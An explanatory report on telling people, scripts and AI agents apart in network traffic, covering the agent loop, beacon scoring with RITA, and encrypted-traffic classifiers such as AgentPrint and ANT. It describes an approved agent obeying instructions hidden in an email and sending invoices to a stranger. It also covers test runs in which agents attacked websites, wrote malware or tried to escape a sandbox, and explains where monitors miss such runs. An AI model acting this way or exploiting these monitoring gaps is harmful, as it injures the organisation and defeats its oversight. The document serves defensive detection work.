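# Telling people, scripts and AI agents apart in an organisation's network traffic

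## Three sources of traffic and the places from which they can be observed

Organisations monitor their computer networks for signs of intrusion, misuse and faults. Most of what they keep is records of connections, showing which machine contacted which, when, and how many bytes and packets went each way. Engineers call each record a flow, and it does not include the content of the exchange.

Analysts have long sorted network traffic by its cause. Human traffic is what people cause directly by clicking, typing or opening something. The rest is scripted traffic, which comes from programs that follow steps fixed in advance, such as a backup job, a monitoring check or a crawler that copies web pages for a search engine.

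AI agents fit neither class well. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a working definition of an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. The language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses each action, and the tools are ordinary programs that carry it out. Agent traffic is all the network traffic that this process causes, including the agent's exchanges with the model. A commercial coding assistant meets the definition, as does a home-made script of a few dozen lines, but a chatbot that only answers does not.

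### One task, done three ways

Suppose an accounts clerk needs last month's supplier invoices. She can sign in to her mail and four supplier portals herself, download the files, and save them in a shared folder. Or a colleague can write a script that repeats these steps every night at two o'clock. Or she can tell an agent to "find what is missing" and leave it to run. The agent compares the folder with the list of suppliers and finds that three invoices are missing. It finds one in the mailbox, follows a link in an old message to a portal for another, and searches the web for the third supplier's new address. If nothing is missing next month, the agent may stop after two steps.

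| What varies from run to run | Clerk | Nightly script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Start, pace and pauses all vary | Same start; a few seconds of drift when a server is slow | Starts when someone asks; gaps depend on the model and the tools |
| Order of steps | Habit, with detours | None until someone edits the script | The model picks each step after reading the last result |
| Destinations | Mail, portals, the odd unrelated site | Mail and portals only | The model service, plus wherever the search leads |
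| Volume | Number of invoices, plus all that a browser loads with each page | Number of invoices | Difficulty of the search: a few exchanges or hundreds |

These are tendencies, since a programmer can add random delays to a script and some clerks work at a very regular pace. An agent can also write a script and schedule it to run every night. Those runs are scripted traffic even though no person wrote the steps, because the three categories describe what causes the traffic when it is sent, which may not be what set it up.

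### The agent loop

An agent's traffic follows from the way it works. InfoQ (2026) set out the cycle for Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, and Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own agent, Claude Code. With the network side added, it runs like this:

1. The agent makes a model call. It packs the user's request, with its other instructions, into a message and sends it to the model service. On the network this is an encrypted upload.
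2. The model chooses an action. Its output comes back as a stream, which may contain reasoning, a request to use a tool, or both. On the network this is a run of packets in the other direction.
3. The agent runs the tool. The traffic now depends on the tool: reading a file on the laptop causes none, while opening a web page causes a lookup of the site's name and then a download.
4. The agent adds the result to the conversation. This step causes no traffic by itself.
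5. The agent makes the next model call, with the longer conversation as its input. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer in place of a tool request.

A single user request can set off many rounds. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the prompt grows with the conversation. If the agent resends the whole conversation each time, its uploads get larger as the task goes on, unlike in ordinary browsing, where small requests fetch large pages.

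*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the agent's loop and its network traffic side by side. In one example, Claude Code answered a question using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and bursts of traffic appeared near the start of each stage of the work. Searching the web and fetching a page, which a user would hardly tell apart, left different traces. During the search, most of the traffic went to the model service, because Claude Code hands searches over to that service, so an analyst looking for visits to a search engine would have missed it. When the agent fetched a particular page, the records showed a name lookup and a download from the site itself.

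Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers tools and data in a common format, and any agent that supports the standard can call them. Some servers run elsewhere on the internet, so calls to them cross the network. Others run on the laptop itself. Canale and Soulis explain that the agent starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it inside the machine, where network sensors cannot detect them. A local server that queries a database or a website will still cause network traffic, under the user's permissions.

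The timing of the loop depends on how many agents take part. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues, 2026) measured the gaps between model calls while groups of four agents discussed tasks, 500 times in each of three arrangements. When the agents took turns, the median gap was about 4.5 seconds and no gap in the discussion was shorter than 50 milliseconds. When one agent made a proposal and the others reviewed it simultaneously, more than half of the gaps were shorter than 50 milliseconds. When every agent sent messages to every other, 38% of the gaps were that short.

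The group also tested an assumption that engineers often make about large numbers of human users, that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. The assumption failed in all three arrangements because the timing depended on how the agents coordinated, with no user clicking between requests. The experiment used one small model on a test network and left outside tools for later work, so the exact gaps between requests will not carry over to a commercial agent. The difference between taking turns and working in parallel probably will carry over, since it follows from the system's design.

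### Browsers, laptops and the cloud

Where an agent runs decides who can observe this loop at all.

A browsing agent operates a web browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues, 2026) places such agents last in a series of automated visitors, after simple scrapers and automation frameworks. Simple scrapers fetch a page's text but cannot run its code. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright drive a real browser through scripted clicks. Most browsing agents combine such a framework with a language model, so they can follow instructions in plain words and handle pages that nobody wrote a script for. Some run on the user's own computer, where they may share the user's IP address and browser, while others run in a data centre.

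Coding agents on a laptop usually work from the command line. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can help with anything a user can do from there, including writing documents and searching files as well as building software. Its traffic includes model calls, downloads of software packages, uploads to code repositories and connections to anything else its commands contact. An agent can also use a model that runs on the same laptop, in which case the model calls never leave the machine and only the tools produce outside traffic.

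An organisation can observe almost nothing that an agent in the cloud does. GitHub, a Microsoft service for storing code, offers a coding agent that edits files and runs tools on GitHub's servers. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from their detector because the agents leave no trace on the laptop. The office network may carry the employee's request and, later, the result. If the clerk's invoice agent ran this way, its visits to the supplier portals would come from a data centre that her employer does not control.

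### Why two categories no longer suffice

Agents often run on a person's credentials. When the invoice agent opens the clerk's mailbox, the mail server records the clerk's account, so any rule that equates the account with the person wrongly attributes the access to the clerk. Scripts can also run on a person's password, but careful administrators give them their own accounts. A personal agent, by design, starts with access to everything its user can already reach.

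Time of day and speed can also mislead. A security officer at Exabeam, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, argues in the TechRadar opinion piece *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that activity at three in the morning is not suspicious in an agent, and that one workflow can touch dozens of services within seconds. The piece gives no measurements, but the timings from Lamagna and colleagues support part of it, since parallel agents issue calls faster than anyone can click. An agent that takes its steps one at a time, several seconds apart, is much closer to human pace, so speed identifies only some agents.

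Analysts recognise a script by its repeated steps, but Lamagna and colleagues point out that an agent system's sequence of calls depends on the model's reasoning and the results of its tools as well as on program code. An agent can therefore use a person's account, run at the hours a script would, and take a path through the network that resembles neither. A classifier limited to "human" or "bot" has no suitable category for it.

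Companies that filter visitors to websites have started to change their categories accordingly. In *Bad Bots in the Agentic Age* (Chang, 2026), an executive of the French technology company Thales explained why its yearly report on bots (automated visitors) now names AI agents as a third category beside "good" and "bad" bots. Thales (2026) attributed 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025 to bots, up from 51% the year before. Bad bots made up 40% of all traffic, good bots 13% and people 47%. Blocked requests from AI-driven bots rose from 2 million to 25 million a day.

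The split into 40, 13 and 47 adds up to 100, so agents, though named as a third category, have no figure of their own. According to a footnote, Thales widened its coverage of AI bots in 2025, so part of the rise may come from better counting. Of the AI traffic that Thales could detect, 85% came from crawlers gathering material to train models and 15% from "fetchers" that act on a user's prompt. The crawlers are scripts in the sense used here. Thales's count excludes software that neither declared itself nor set off an alarm.

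*The 2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, by a second vendor, HUMAN Security, drew on the traffic of around 1,200 customers. According to the summary in *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), the report found that agent traffic grew sharply during 2025 but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Both vendors describe visits to their customers' websites and online services. Neither measured traffic inside an organisation, where backups, software updates and monitoring produce a quite different mixture.

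### Software, agent, owner, permission, harm

"Good bot" and "bad bot" are judgements about harm, while "AI agent" names a kind of software that can be either good or bad. Putting all three labels in one list mixes the question of whether traffic is harmful with the question of what kind of software sent it, and the two need different evidence.

In the invoice run, requests at identical intervals through the night suggest that software is making them. The regular timing doesn't show whether that software is an agent. A connection to a model service is only partial evidence of one, because an ordinary chat window makes the same connection. An agent can also be confused with what Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin, a program that acts just like an agent but talks to a service that is not an AI model. To establish whose activity it is, an analyst needs an account, a device or a signature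 that ties it to someone.

The agent's behaviour does not show whether it is permitted. Canale and Soulis treat authorisation as a matter of identity and policy. A tool's packets look the same before and after the finance department approves it. Whether an agent is harmful is a separate question from whether it is permitted. An unapproved agent may only collect invoices. If an approved agent reads an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions, it may obey them and send the invoices to a stranger. Every step of that theft would come from a known program on a known laptop under a valid account.

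### Five observation points

Which of these questions an organisation can answer depends on where it collects its evidence.

| Observation point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network sensor | Addresses, times, packet sizes, bytes each way; often the name of the destination | Content; the program behind a connection; laptops outside the office; models that run on the laptop |
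| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Full web addresses and the content of requests that pass through it | The program that sent a request; traffic that goes around the proxy; work inside the laptop |
| Endpoint (a laptop, desktop or server) | Which program opened a connection, what started it, what else it ran, how its user configured it | Agents in the cloud; often agents inside virtual machines; devices that the organisation does not manage |
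| Sign-in and application logs | Account, time, source address, actions within the application, permissions that users have granted | Whether a person or an agent was using the account; everything outside the application |
| Website with its own page script | Network address, request headers, traits of the browser, mouse movements, typing | What the visitor does elsewhere; browser traits and input from visitors that do not run the script |

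Encryption hides the content of traffic from a network sensor but leaves packet sizes and timing visible, which is the starting point of *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025). An agent's alternation between model and tools shows up in both. The sensor can't always identify the destination, because many model services share addresses with unrelated websites through content-delivery networks, and a newer form of encryption, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the server name that browsers used to send unencrypted. Even when the destination is known, it does not show which program on a laptop made the call, since an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same model service look the same to a sensor or a proxy, as Canale and Soulis observe.

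The five records of the invoice agent's activity would barely overlap. The sensor would log traffic alternating between a model service and some supplier sites. A decrypting proxy could also record the words "find what is missing". Monitoring software on the laptop could identify the program that started the browser. The mail server's log would show the clerk's account running a series of searches over lunch, and a supplier's web server would record details of the browser that connected. Joining the records requires accurate clocks and a shared identifier, and the supplier's record belongs to another company.

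Much research on telling people from bots relies on mouse and typing data, which an organisation can collect from its own web applications, such as its expenses system or customer portal, but not from its employees' visits to other websites. A browser passes mouse movements and keystrokes to the code of the page on which they occur, and the website receives them only if its owner has put a script in the page to collect them. They do not appear in flow records or sign-in logs. A method that separates people from agents by their mouse movements may therefore work very well for a shop guarding its checkout but be of no use to the same shop's security team when it looks at traffic leaving the office.

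### How to score a detector

Many detectors compare new activity with a baseline, which is a description of normal activity. A baseline for the clerk might include her usual hours, the applications she opens and the amount she downloads. The detector raises an alert when activity departs from the baseline, and the usefulness of its alerts can be judged by counting how many are true and how many are false.

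Recall is the share of target cases that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can make a poor detector look good. Li and colleagues tested an existing traffic classifier called FlowLens on 209 agent runs, 189 benign and 20 malicious. Its accuracy was 92.3%, but it found only 4 of the 20 malicious runs, a recall of 0.20. All four of its alerts were correct, so its precision was 1.00 and its false-positive rate was zero. Its F1 score was 0.33. A detector that never raised an alert would have had an accuracy of 90.4% on the same runs.

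Precision also depends on how rare the target is. If half of 10,000 sessions come from agents, a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 4,500 correct alerts and 50 false ones. If only ten sessions come from agents, the same detector raises 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an analyst must open about twelve alerts to find one agent.

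## Regular timing as a sign of software: the beacon score

The times in a flow record are sometimes enough to recognise software. A person opens a website when they have a reason to, so the intervals vary. Malware on an office laptop usually runs on a timer. The organisation's firewall stops the malware's operator from connecting to it from outside, so the malware has to contact the operator's server, request instructions, wait and repeat the request. This repeated connection to one destination is called a beacon.

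RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics) is an open-source tool that searches flow records for beacons. Active Countermeasures, the company that released it, explains why it uses timing with the example of a backdoor that hid its instructions in an ordinary field of a web page and connected every 30 seconds. A rule that looked for the hidden text would fail as soon as the attacker changed that text. The 30-second interval would stay the same, but an analyst has to look across hours of connections to find it.

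Black Hills Information Security's *Detecting Malware Beacons With Zeek and RITA* describes the method as comparing the connections between two machines with a perfect beacon, which connects at a steady interval and sends the same amount of data each time. Connections score higher the more closely they match this pattern.

### From connection records to a score

RITA reads the logs of Zeek, a network monitor that writes one entry per connection. RITA groups the entries by source and destination, so each pair of machines gets its own score. For each pair, it subtracts each connection's start time from the next one's to get a series of times between connection starts.

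A training exercise from Active Countermeasures shows students how to find the gaps between connections by subtracting connection times by hand. In its sample, one machine contacted another about every 1.07 seconds, with hardly any variation. An older version of RITA counted 108,858 connections between the two and gave them the maximum score of 1. Its output listed the asymmetry and spread of both the gaps and the amount of data sent. In *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, Sohail (2026) identifies these measures as Bowley skewness and median absolute deviation, which RITA converts into a score between 0 and 1.

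Version 5 gives the score as a whole number, so an analyst can search for pairs that score 90 or above. Its README, Active Countermeasures' *RITA (Real Intelligence Threat Analytics)*, contains no formula and refers users to a configuration guide for adjusting the scoring. A score of 90 may therefore mean slightly different things in two organisations. The two measures alone do not determine the score, because version 5 also scores the histogram, a chart of how often each length of gap occurs.

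Active Countermeasures tested this on beacons from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use. Its *Malware of the Day* reports a 24-hour run with a beacon every 30 seconds. Of the 2,880 connections expected, 2,859 came at exactly that interval, and three others came after 2, 28 and 174 seconds. RITA gave the pair of hosts its top rating, "Critical".

Cobalt Strike can also vary the wait at random. With a variation of 25%, the gaps ran from 22 to 30 seconds and clustered around 26, and RITA again rated the pair Critical. When the company lengthened the wait to five minutes, the histogram broke up into scattered peaks but still scored 100%, because RITA smooths out local bumps before scoring the shape. In these tests, RITA also detected evidence besides timing. No other connection used the same browser identification, which would make any program stand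 out.

### Skewness and spread in three series of gaps

Both measures use the quartiles of the gaps, sorted by length. The median, Q2, is the middle gap, Q1 is the median of the shorter half, and Q3 is the median of the longer half. When the number of gaps is odd, one common convention leaves the overall median out of both halves.

Bowley skewness is (Q1 + Q3 − 2·Q2) / (Q3 − Q1). It is 0 when the quartiles are equally far from the median, and it approaches 1 when the upper quartile is much further from the median than the lower quartile is. Median absolute deviation measures spread. It is the median of the absolute differences between each gap and the median gap, in seconds.

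Here are three invented series of nine gaps each, in seconds:

- Script: 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63
- Agent: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8, 12, 20, 45
- Person: 2, 5, 9, 30, 40, 180, 600, 900, 2400

For the agent, the median is 3. The shorter half is 1, 1, 2, 2, so Q1 is 1.5, and the longer half is 8, 12, 20, 45, so Q3 is 16. The skewness is (1.5 + 16 − 6) / (16 − 1.5), or 11.5 / 14.5, which is 0.79. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 9, 17 and 42, and the middle one is 2.

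| Series | Q1 | Median | Q3 | Bowley skewness | Median absolute deviation | Deviation divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 58.5 | 60 | 61.5 | 0 | 1 s | 0.02 |
| Agent | 1.5 | 3 | 16 | 0.79 | 2 s | 0.67 |
| Person | 7 | 40 | 750 | 0.91 | 38 s | 0.95 |

This agent resembles the person in skewness, since both have many short gaps and a few long ones, but it resembles the script in spread, with a median absolute deviation of 2 seconds against the script's 1. The numbers are illustrative, but the two measures can conflict in this way whenever most gaps are short, because the spread in seconds is then small even if the gaps are uneven. A deviation of 2 seconds is small relative to a one-minute wait but large relative to a three-second wait.

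Dividing the deviation by the median, as in the last column, moves the agent's value back towards the person's. The software company Elastic offers a beacon detector that uses such relative measures. It sets one limit on how much the amount of data varies relative to its average, and another on the relative variance in the number of connections per time window. Raising either limit finds more beacons but also flags more traffic that is not a beacon.

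A rare long gap hardly affects a median. One pair in the Active Countermeasures exercise made 210 connections, mostly 300 seconds apart. Its longest and shortest gaps differed by more than eight hours, perhaps because someone had switched the machine off, but RITA still calculated a spread of zero and a score of 0.838. An average would have hidden the five-minute rhythm. The score doesn't show what the program was for, though, and five minutes is as natural an interval for a mail program or a monitoring check as for malware.

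### Why an agent's gaps are uneven, and when they are not

Most of the unevenness comes from the time the model takes to answer. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) calculates this as the wait for the first token plus the time per token multiplied by the number of tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Cisco's example for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, is about 20 milliseconds per token. After the initial wait, a 50-token request to open a file then takes one second, and a 2,000-token draft of a letter takes 40 seconds. The network adds only 20 to 50 milliseconds.

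The tools add their own delays. Reading a local file is almost instant, but a slow supplier portal may take half a minute, and some agents wait for their user to approve a step. None of these delays follows a timer, so the gaps vary within a single task.

An agent that runs on a schedule, however, can connect at regular intervals. Suppose the accounts clerk from the earlier example tells her agent to check the mailbox every five minutes. If a timer starts each check, the gaps between connections to the mail server will be close to 300 seconds, and both measures will be near zero. RITA will then score the agent's timing like a script's, even if the model does something different with each message it finds.

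If the agent instead starts its five-minute wait after finishing each check, its working time adds to the gap. Adding 300 seconds to the invented agent series gives 301, 301, 302, 302, 303, 308, 312, 320 and 345. These gaps look regular, but the skewness is still 0.79 and the deviation still 2 seconds, because adding a constant shifts every quartile by the same amount. Only the relative spread changes, falling from 0.67 to less than 0.01.

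RITA scores each pair of machines separately, so one agent can receive several different scores. The clerk's agent may contact the mail server every five minutes but call the model only when new mail arrives. Its connections to the mail server would then score high and those to the model service low. Her own mail program would also score high if it checked for messages in the background while she was at lunch. A high score is good evidence that a timer is running, but a low score could come from a person, an agent working through a task, or malware that connects at irregular intervals.

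A low score may also mean that the log holds too little data. Programs often send many requests over one connection that stays open, so the log has a single record and RITA has no gaps to measure. RITA searches for unusually long connections separately. In Sohail's testbed, standard sensors raised almost no alerts on simulated traffic between agents and their tools. The simulated malware also scored zero, because the testbed recorded too few connections for RITA to calculate a score. The experiment therefore cannot show that the score separates agents from malware.

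### Duration, speed and direction

Cisco also used measurements from internet providers' networks to compare the length and volume of AI inference flows, in which a device sends a request to a model and receives its output, with those of other web flows.

| Measurement by Cisco | AI inference | Other web traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration of a flow | 1.29 s | 0.64 s |
| Median rate | 338 kbit/s | 3,803 kbit/s |
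| Median ratio of download to upload | 21 | 145 |
| Flows that upload more than they download | 9% | About 0.5% |

A model produces its answer one token at a time, which makes inference flows slow and agents' gaps uneven. A web server, by contrast, sends a page that already exists. Cisco attributes the larger share of uploads to the context that users and programs include in their requests, and expects that share to grow with the use of agents. Most inference flows still download far more than they upload.

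The 9% is a share of inference flows, which a person typing into a chat window also produces. Nair and Kurup (2026) use Cisco's figures in *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* to design a network label for agents, and point out that Cisco's report describes inference flows rather than agent sessions as such.

A heavy upload is weak evidence even of inference. Suppose an organisation records 10,000 web flows in an hour, 100 of them to a model, and that Cisco's percentages apply. A rule that flags every upload-heavy flow would find 9 of the 100 and raise about 50 false alerts, so only about one alert in seven would be correct. Counting upload-heavy flows per laptop over a day would help somewhat, since an agent makes many model calls, but a laptop that backs up its files to the cloud would also have a high count.

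Cisco measured one agent directly. Its engineers had Open Deep Research, a research agent from the software company LangChain, collect public information about Cisco, from financial news to executives' posts. The agent consulted 44 sources and caused 26.8 megabytes of traffic. Cisco estimated that this was five and a half times as much as a person would have caused doing the same work, and that exchanges with the model accounted for about 70% of the extra traffic. This was a single task, and an agent doing research opens far more pages than most people would. An agent looking for three missing invoices might cause much less traffic.

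Nair and Kurup tested whether their own simulated sessions would differ in the same direction as Cisco's flows. They wrote small client and server programs to imitate an agent, a person and a bulk transfer, and ran 60 sessions of each on one machine. Four of the 60 agent sessions (6.7%) were heavy on uploads, and none of the others were. The agent sessions lasted 0.50 seconds on average, compared with 0.25 for the simulated human sessions. But the researchers designed all three kinds of traffic themselves, and they acknowledge that the agreement with Cisco is "partly by construction". The test shows that their programs behave as intended, which is useful for the rest of their work but adds almost nothing to Cisco's evidence.

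In the same test, packets arrived so much more evenly within agent sessions than within human sessions that the two sets of values did not overlap. This regularity occurs inside a single connection, where a model's output arrives token by token, whereas RITA scores the gaps between connections. The result also depended on the test traffic running between programs on one machine, without crossing a real network. When Nair and Kurup added an artificial network delay in a later experiment, one of the timing measures in their trained classifier stopped separating agents from people.

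## What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent's work

A beacon score uses little more than connection start times. A sensor that records every packet also captures each packet's size, direction and arrival time, and usually its destination, even when encryption hides the content. Researchers have trained classifiers on these recordings to infer which agent someone is using, what the agent is doing, and whether the work is malicious.

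### From packet sizes to a verdict

Encryption hides the text of a message but barely changes its length. With the encryption that most web services use, the encrypted size equals the original size plus a small constant (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025, *Whisper Leak*). Model services stream their answers one or a few tokens at a time, so packet sizes reflect the lengths of the words, and the gaps between packets reflect the speed of the model.

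Packets also come in bursts, which Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) define in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* as unbroken series of packets travelling in the same direction. They had ten small language models answer the same prompts and trained a classifier to name the model behind each answer, where a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time with 168 measurements of the traffic, and 94.2% with the burst measurements alone. In a related test, the total volume of the answer gave only 23% accuracy, so the way a service divides up its output identifies it much better than the amount it sends.

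A classifier of this kind learns from labelled examples. Researchers run known tasks, record the packets and label each recording. A program reduces each recording to numbers, such as the median size of a burst, and a learning algorithm looks for combinations of numbers that separate the labels. Given a new recording, the classifier picks the label that fits best. The simplest design always picks one of its training labels, even if none applies.

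A classifier may also be accurate only for the set-up it was trained on. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of agents working on ten kinds of task, from bargaining to bug fixing. Their classifier identified the task correctly 83% of the time when the training and test teams were organised in the same way. They then trained it on teams in which every agent talked to every other and tested it on teams with a central planner, and also did the reverse. Accuracy fell to 52%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. An update that changes how a commercial agent organises its work could plausibly cause a similar drop, so a security team would have to keep recording new examples.

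### Recognising 50 agents from browser traffic

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* introduced AgentPrint in October 2025, a system that analyses the traffic between a user's browser and an agent in the cloud. The agents were GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular jobs, such as drawing diagrams or searching research papers. The researchers chose 50 of the most popular and wrote 150 prompts for each. They used the automation framework Selenium to enter the prompts in a browser and another program to save the packets, which produced 7,311 usable recordings.

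OpenAI's servers ran these agents and made their tool calls, so the calls never crossed the recorded connection, but they did affect the timing and size of the traffic that crossed it. When an agent generated an image, the recording showed some text, a pause and then a large burst. When an agent drew a diagram, the recording showed a description of the layout and then a long idle period. AgentPrint cuts each recording into 1,800 equal time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each direction in every slice, and passes the counts to a neural network.

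AgentPrint's F1 score, averaged over the 50 agents, was 0.866 using all the browser's traffic, including whatever it loaded from other companies' sites. With only the connection to OpenAI, the score was 0.824. The researchers also tested AgentPrint on a mixture that included 166 other agents, which it was supposed to reject as unknown, and the score with all browser traffic fell slightly, to 0.848.

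AgentPrint also sorted conversations into five activities: calling an outside service, analysing a document, generating an image, sending the user to another site, and answering in plain text. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.924 for this test in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix. Everyday use would probably be harder to classify, because the researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's speciality, discarded text-only answers of fewer than 500 characters, and assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time.

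The team's main concern was privacy, because an observer who learns which agents a person uses over several weeks may be able to infer the person's job. The team matched each agent with work activities in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and ranked about a dozen job categories by how well they fitted a person's five preferred agents. For simulated users in the occupations where language models are most useful, the correct category was among the top three in 73.9% of cases. The figure was 58.9% across all 923 occupations and 69.1% for 49 real people.

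The team did not record any of these users' traffic. A language model played the simulated users and chose the agents that would help with each job, while the real people chose from a list in a survey. The team then added errors to the resulting lists at AgentPrint's misidentification rate. The sample of 49 people was also uneven, with 33 of them managers, technologists, or clerks and service workers. An observer who knew this mixture in advance could have named those three categories every time and been right for 67% of the people, and 69.1% is barely better than that.

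Jobs with distinctive tools are easier to infer from traffic. A hospital doctor's daily use of a diagnosis agent, for example, reveals much more about their job than a manager's use of a writing assistant. The method's first guess was right about 90% of the time for the six medical workers in the survey and 83% of the time for simulated medical workers.

### ANT's recordings of agents and their tools

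AgentPrint could observe an agent's tools only indirectly. Li and colleagues recorded agents on the machines where they ran, so their data also includes the tools' traffic. Their dataset, Agent Network Traffic (ANT), contains 3,114 runs and 276,417 flows. The agents were Claude Code with three models, OpenAI's Codex, and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They worked on 20 tasks in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Example of a task | Runs | Average flows per run | Average traffic per run |
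|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data work | Fix a reported bug | 516 | 40 | 65 MB |
| General questions | Combine facts from several web pages | 1,014 | 88 | 16 MB |
| Scientific evidence | Check a claim against published papers | 853 | 50 | 10 MB |
| Operating applications | Shop or post in a web application | 315 | 219 | 47 MB |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Break into a deliberately vulnerable website | 416 | 132 | 74 MB |

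Li and colleagues tested whether 13 existing methods could recognise an agent's individual steps, its scenario, and malicious runs. Five of the methods classify each flow separately, then combine the results to classify the run. The other eight treat all the packets in a run as one long sequence. These eight come from research on website fingerprinting, which tries to identify the sites people visit over encrypted connections. The researchers hid the IP addresses so that no method could memorise destinations. A monitoring team would usually have the addresses and might do better.

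The smallest unit in ANT is a step such as a web search or a page fetch. In the run described earlier, the search mostly produced traffic to the model service, while the fetch added a name lookup and a download from the site. A person can easily tell the two apart in that run. To test whether a classifier could do so routinely, Li and colleagues used the agents' logs to cut the recordings into 40,049 steps. A DeepSeek model labelled the steps, and the researchers sorted the labels into 47 groups.

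The best of eight methods for identifying the group from the traffic was right for 46.2% of steps. Always guessing "search" would have been right for 25% of the test steps. The methods mostly succeeded on common steps. In one set of results, 37 of 204 page fetches were misclassified as searches, and 35 of 527 searches as page fetches. Because the addresses were hidden, the methods could not use the plainest difference between the two, which is that a fetch contacts a new site.

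The best method, NetMamba, classified 72.7% of whole runs under the correct scenario, and the worst classified 43.1% correctly. Always choosing "general questions" would have been correct for 34%. Most of the confusion was between general questions and scientific evidence. Across all 13 methods, 35.1% of the scientific runs were misclassified as general questions. This is understandable, because in both scenarios the agent searches, reads and writes an answer, and model calls make up similar shares of the traffic (57% and 59%).

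When Li and colleagues kept only the model calls, eight of the methods did better and average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points. When they removed the model calls, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points. An organisation that can reliably identify connections to model services might therefore learn more about an agent's task by ignoring the agent's other traffic.

### Finding the malicious runs

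All 13 methods separated malicious runs from benign ones with more than 90% accuracy, but seven of them, including FlowLens, found fewer than half of the malicious runs. As the earlier FlowLens example showed, a method can reach that accuracy on these runs without raising any alerts.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs found, of 20 | False alarms, of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alert | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
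| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC, NetMamba | 92.8% | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

AWF, a neural network that classifies traffic by the order and direction of its packets, found three malicious runs but also raised three false alarms, so its accuracy was the same as if it had flagged nothing. NetMamba was the best method at identifying scenarios but missed 15 of the 20 malicious runs.

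The misses depended heavily on the type of attack. Four methods (YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer) found nearly all of the runs in which an agent attacked a website, but none of those in which it wrote malicious code or tried to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. An attack on a website involves scanning and repeated malformed requests, which travel over the network. An agent writing malware exchanges text with a model and runs commands, as it does when writing any other program, and encryption hides the difference. Tik-Tok and three other website-fingerprinting methods did fairly well on all three types of attack, so the traffic contains some evidence of malicious coding. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts to get around a restriction, each followed by another model call, may be part of that evidence.

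Deep Fingerprinting found 17 of the 20 malicious runs, a recall of 0.85, and raised two false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.011. On this test set 17 of its 19 alerts were correct, but almost one test run in ten was malicious, and in most organisations the share would be far lower. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 agent runs are malicious:

- Malicious runs found: 100 × 0.85 = 85
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.011 ≈ 1,099
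- Share of alerts that are correct: 85 ÷ (85 + 1,099) ≈ 7%

An analyst would have to investigate about 14 alerts to find one malicious run, and 15 malicious runs would raise no alert at all.

These figures are uncertain. The test had only 20 malicious runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the recall is about 62% to 97%. The false-positive rate matters more to the result, and it is based on only two false alarms. Its interval is about 0.1% to 3.8%, or 130 to 3,800 false alarms. If the recall stays at 0.85, the share of correct alerts could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The methods with no false alarms have the same problem, because zero in 189 is still compatible with a rate of about 1.6%.

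The test was probably also easier than real use. Li and colleagues split the runs at random within each task, so every type of attack in the test also appeared in the training data. The 3,114 runs cover only 659 distinct assignments, so many test runs probably repeated an assignment from the training data. Pouryousef and colleagues, by contrast, kept all the runs of a task together, so they tested their classifier only on tasks that were not in its training data.

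A security team could reduce the false alarms by requiring a higher score before the classifier raises an alert, but it would then miss more attacks. McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to pick out encrypted conversations with 28 commercial language models about whether money laundering is legal. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find between 5% and 20% of these conversations with no false alarms by requiring a high enough score, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

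The projection goes further than the data can support, because the researchers had at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be two or three in 10,000. If one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, that would mean two or three false alarms for each one that is, and the classifier would miss most of the conversations on the topic.

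### Agent, script or person

All of ANT's traffic comes from agents. The dataset can be used to test whether a method distinguishes an agent that answers questions from one that attacks a website, but it has no traffic from people answering the same questions or scripts downloading the same pages. A classifier trained on ANT's five scenarios would have to label any other traffic, such as a nightly backup, as one of the five. The base-rate calculation above also assumes that someone has already found the 100,000 agent runs among all the other traffic and knows where each run begins and ends.

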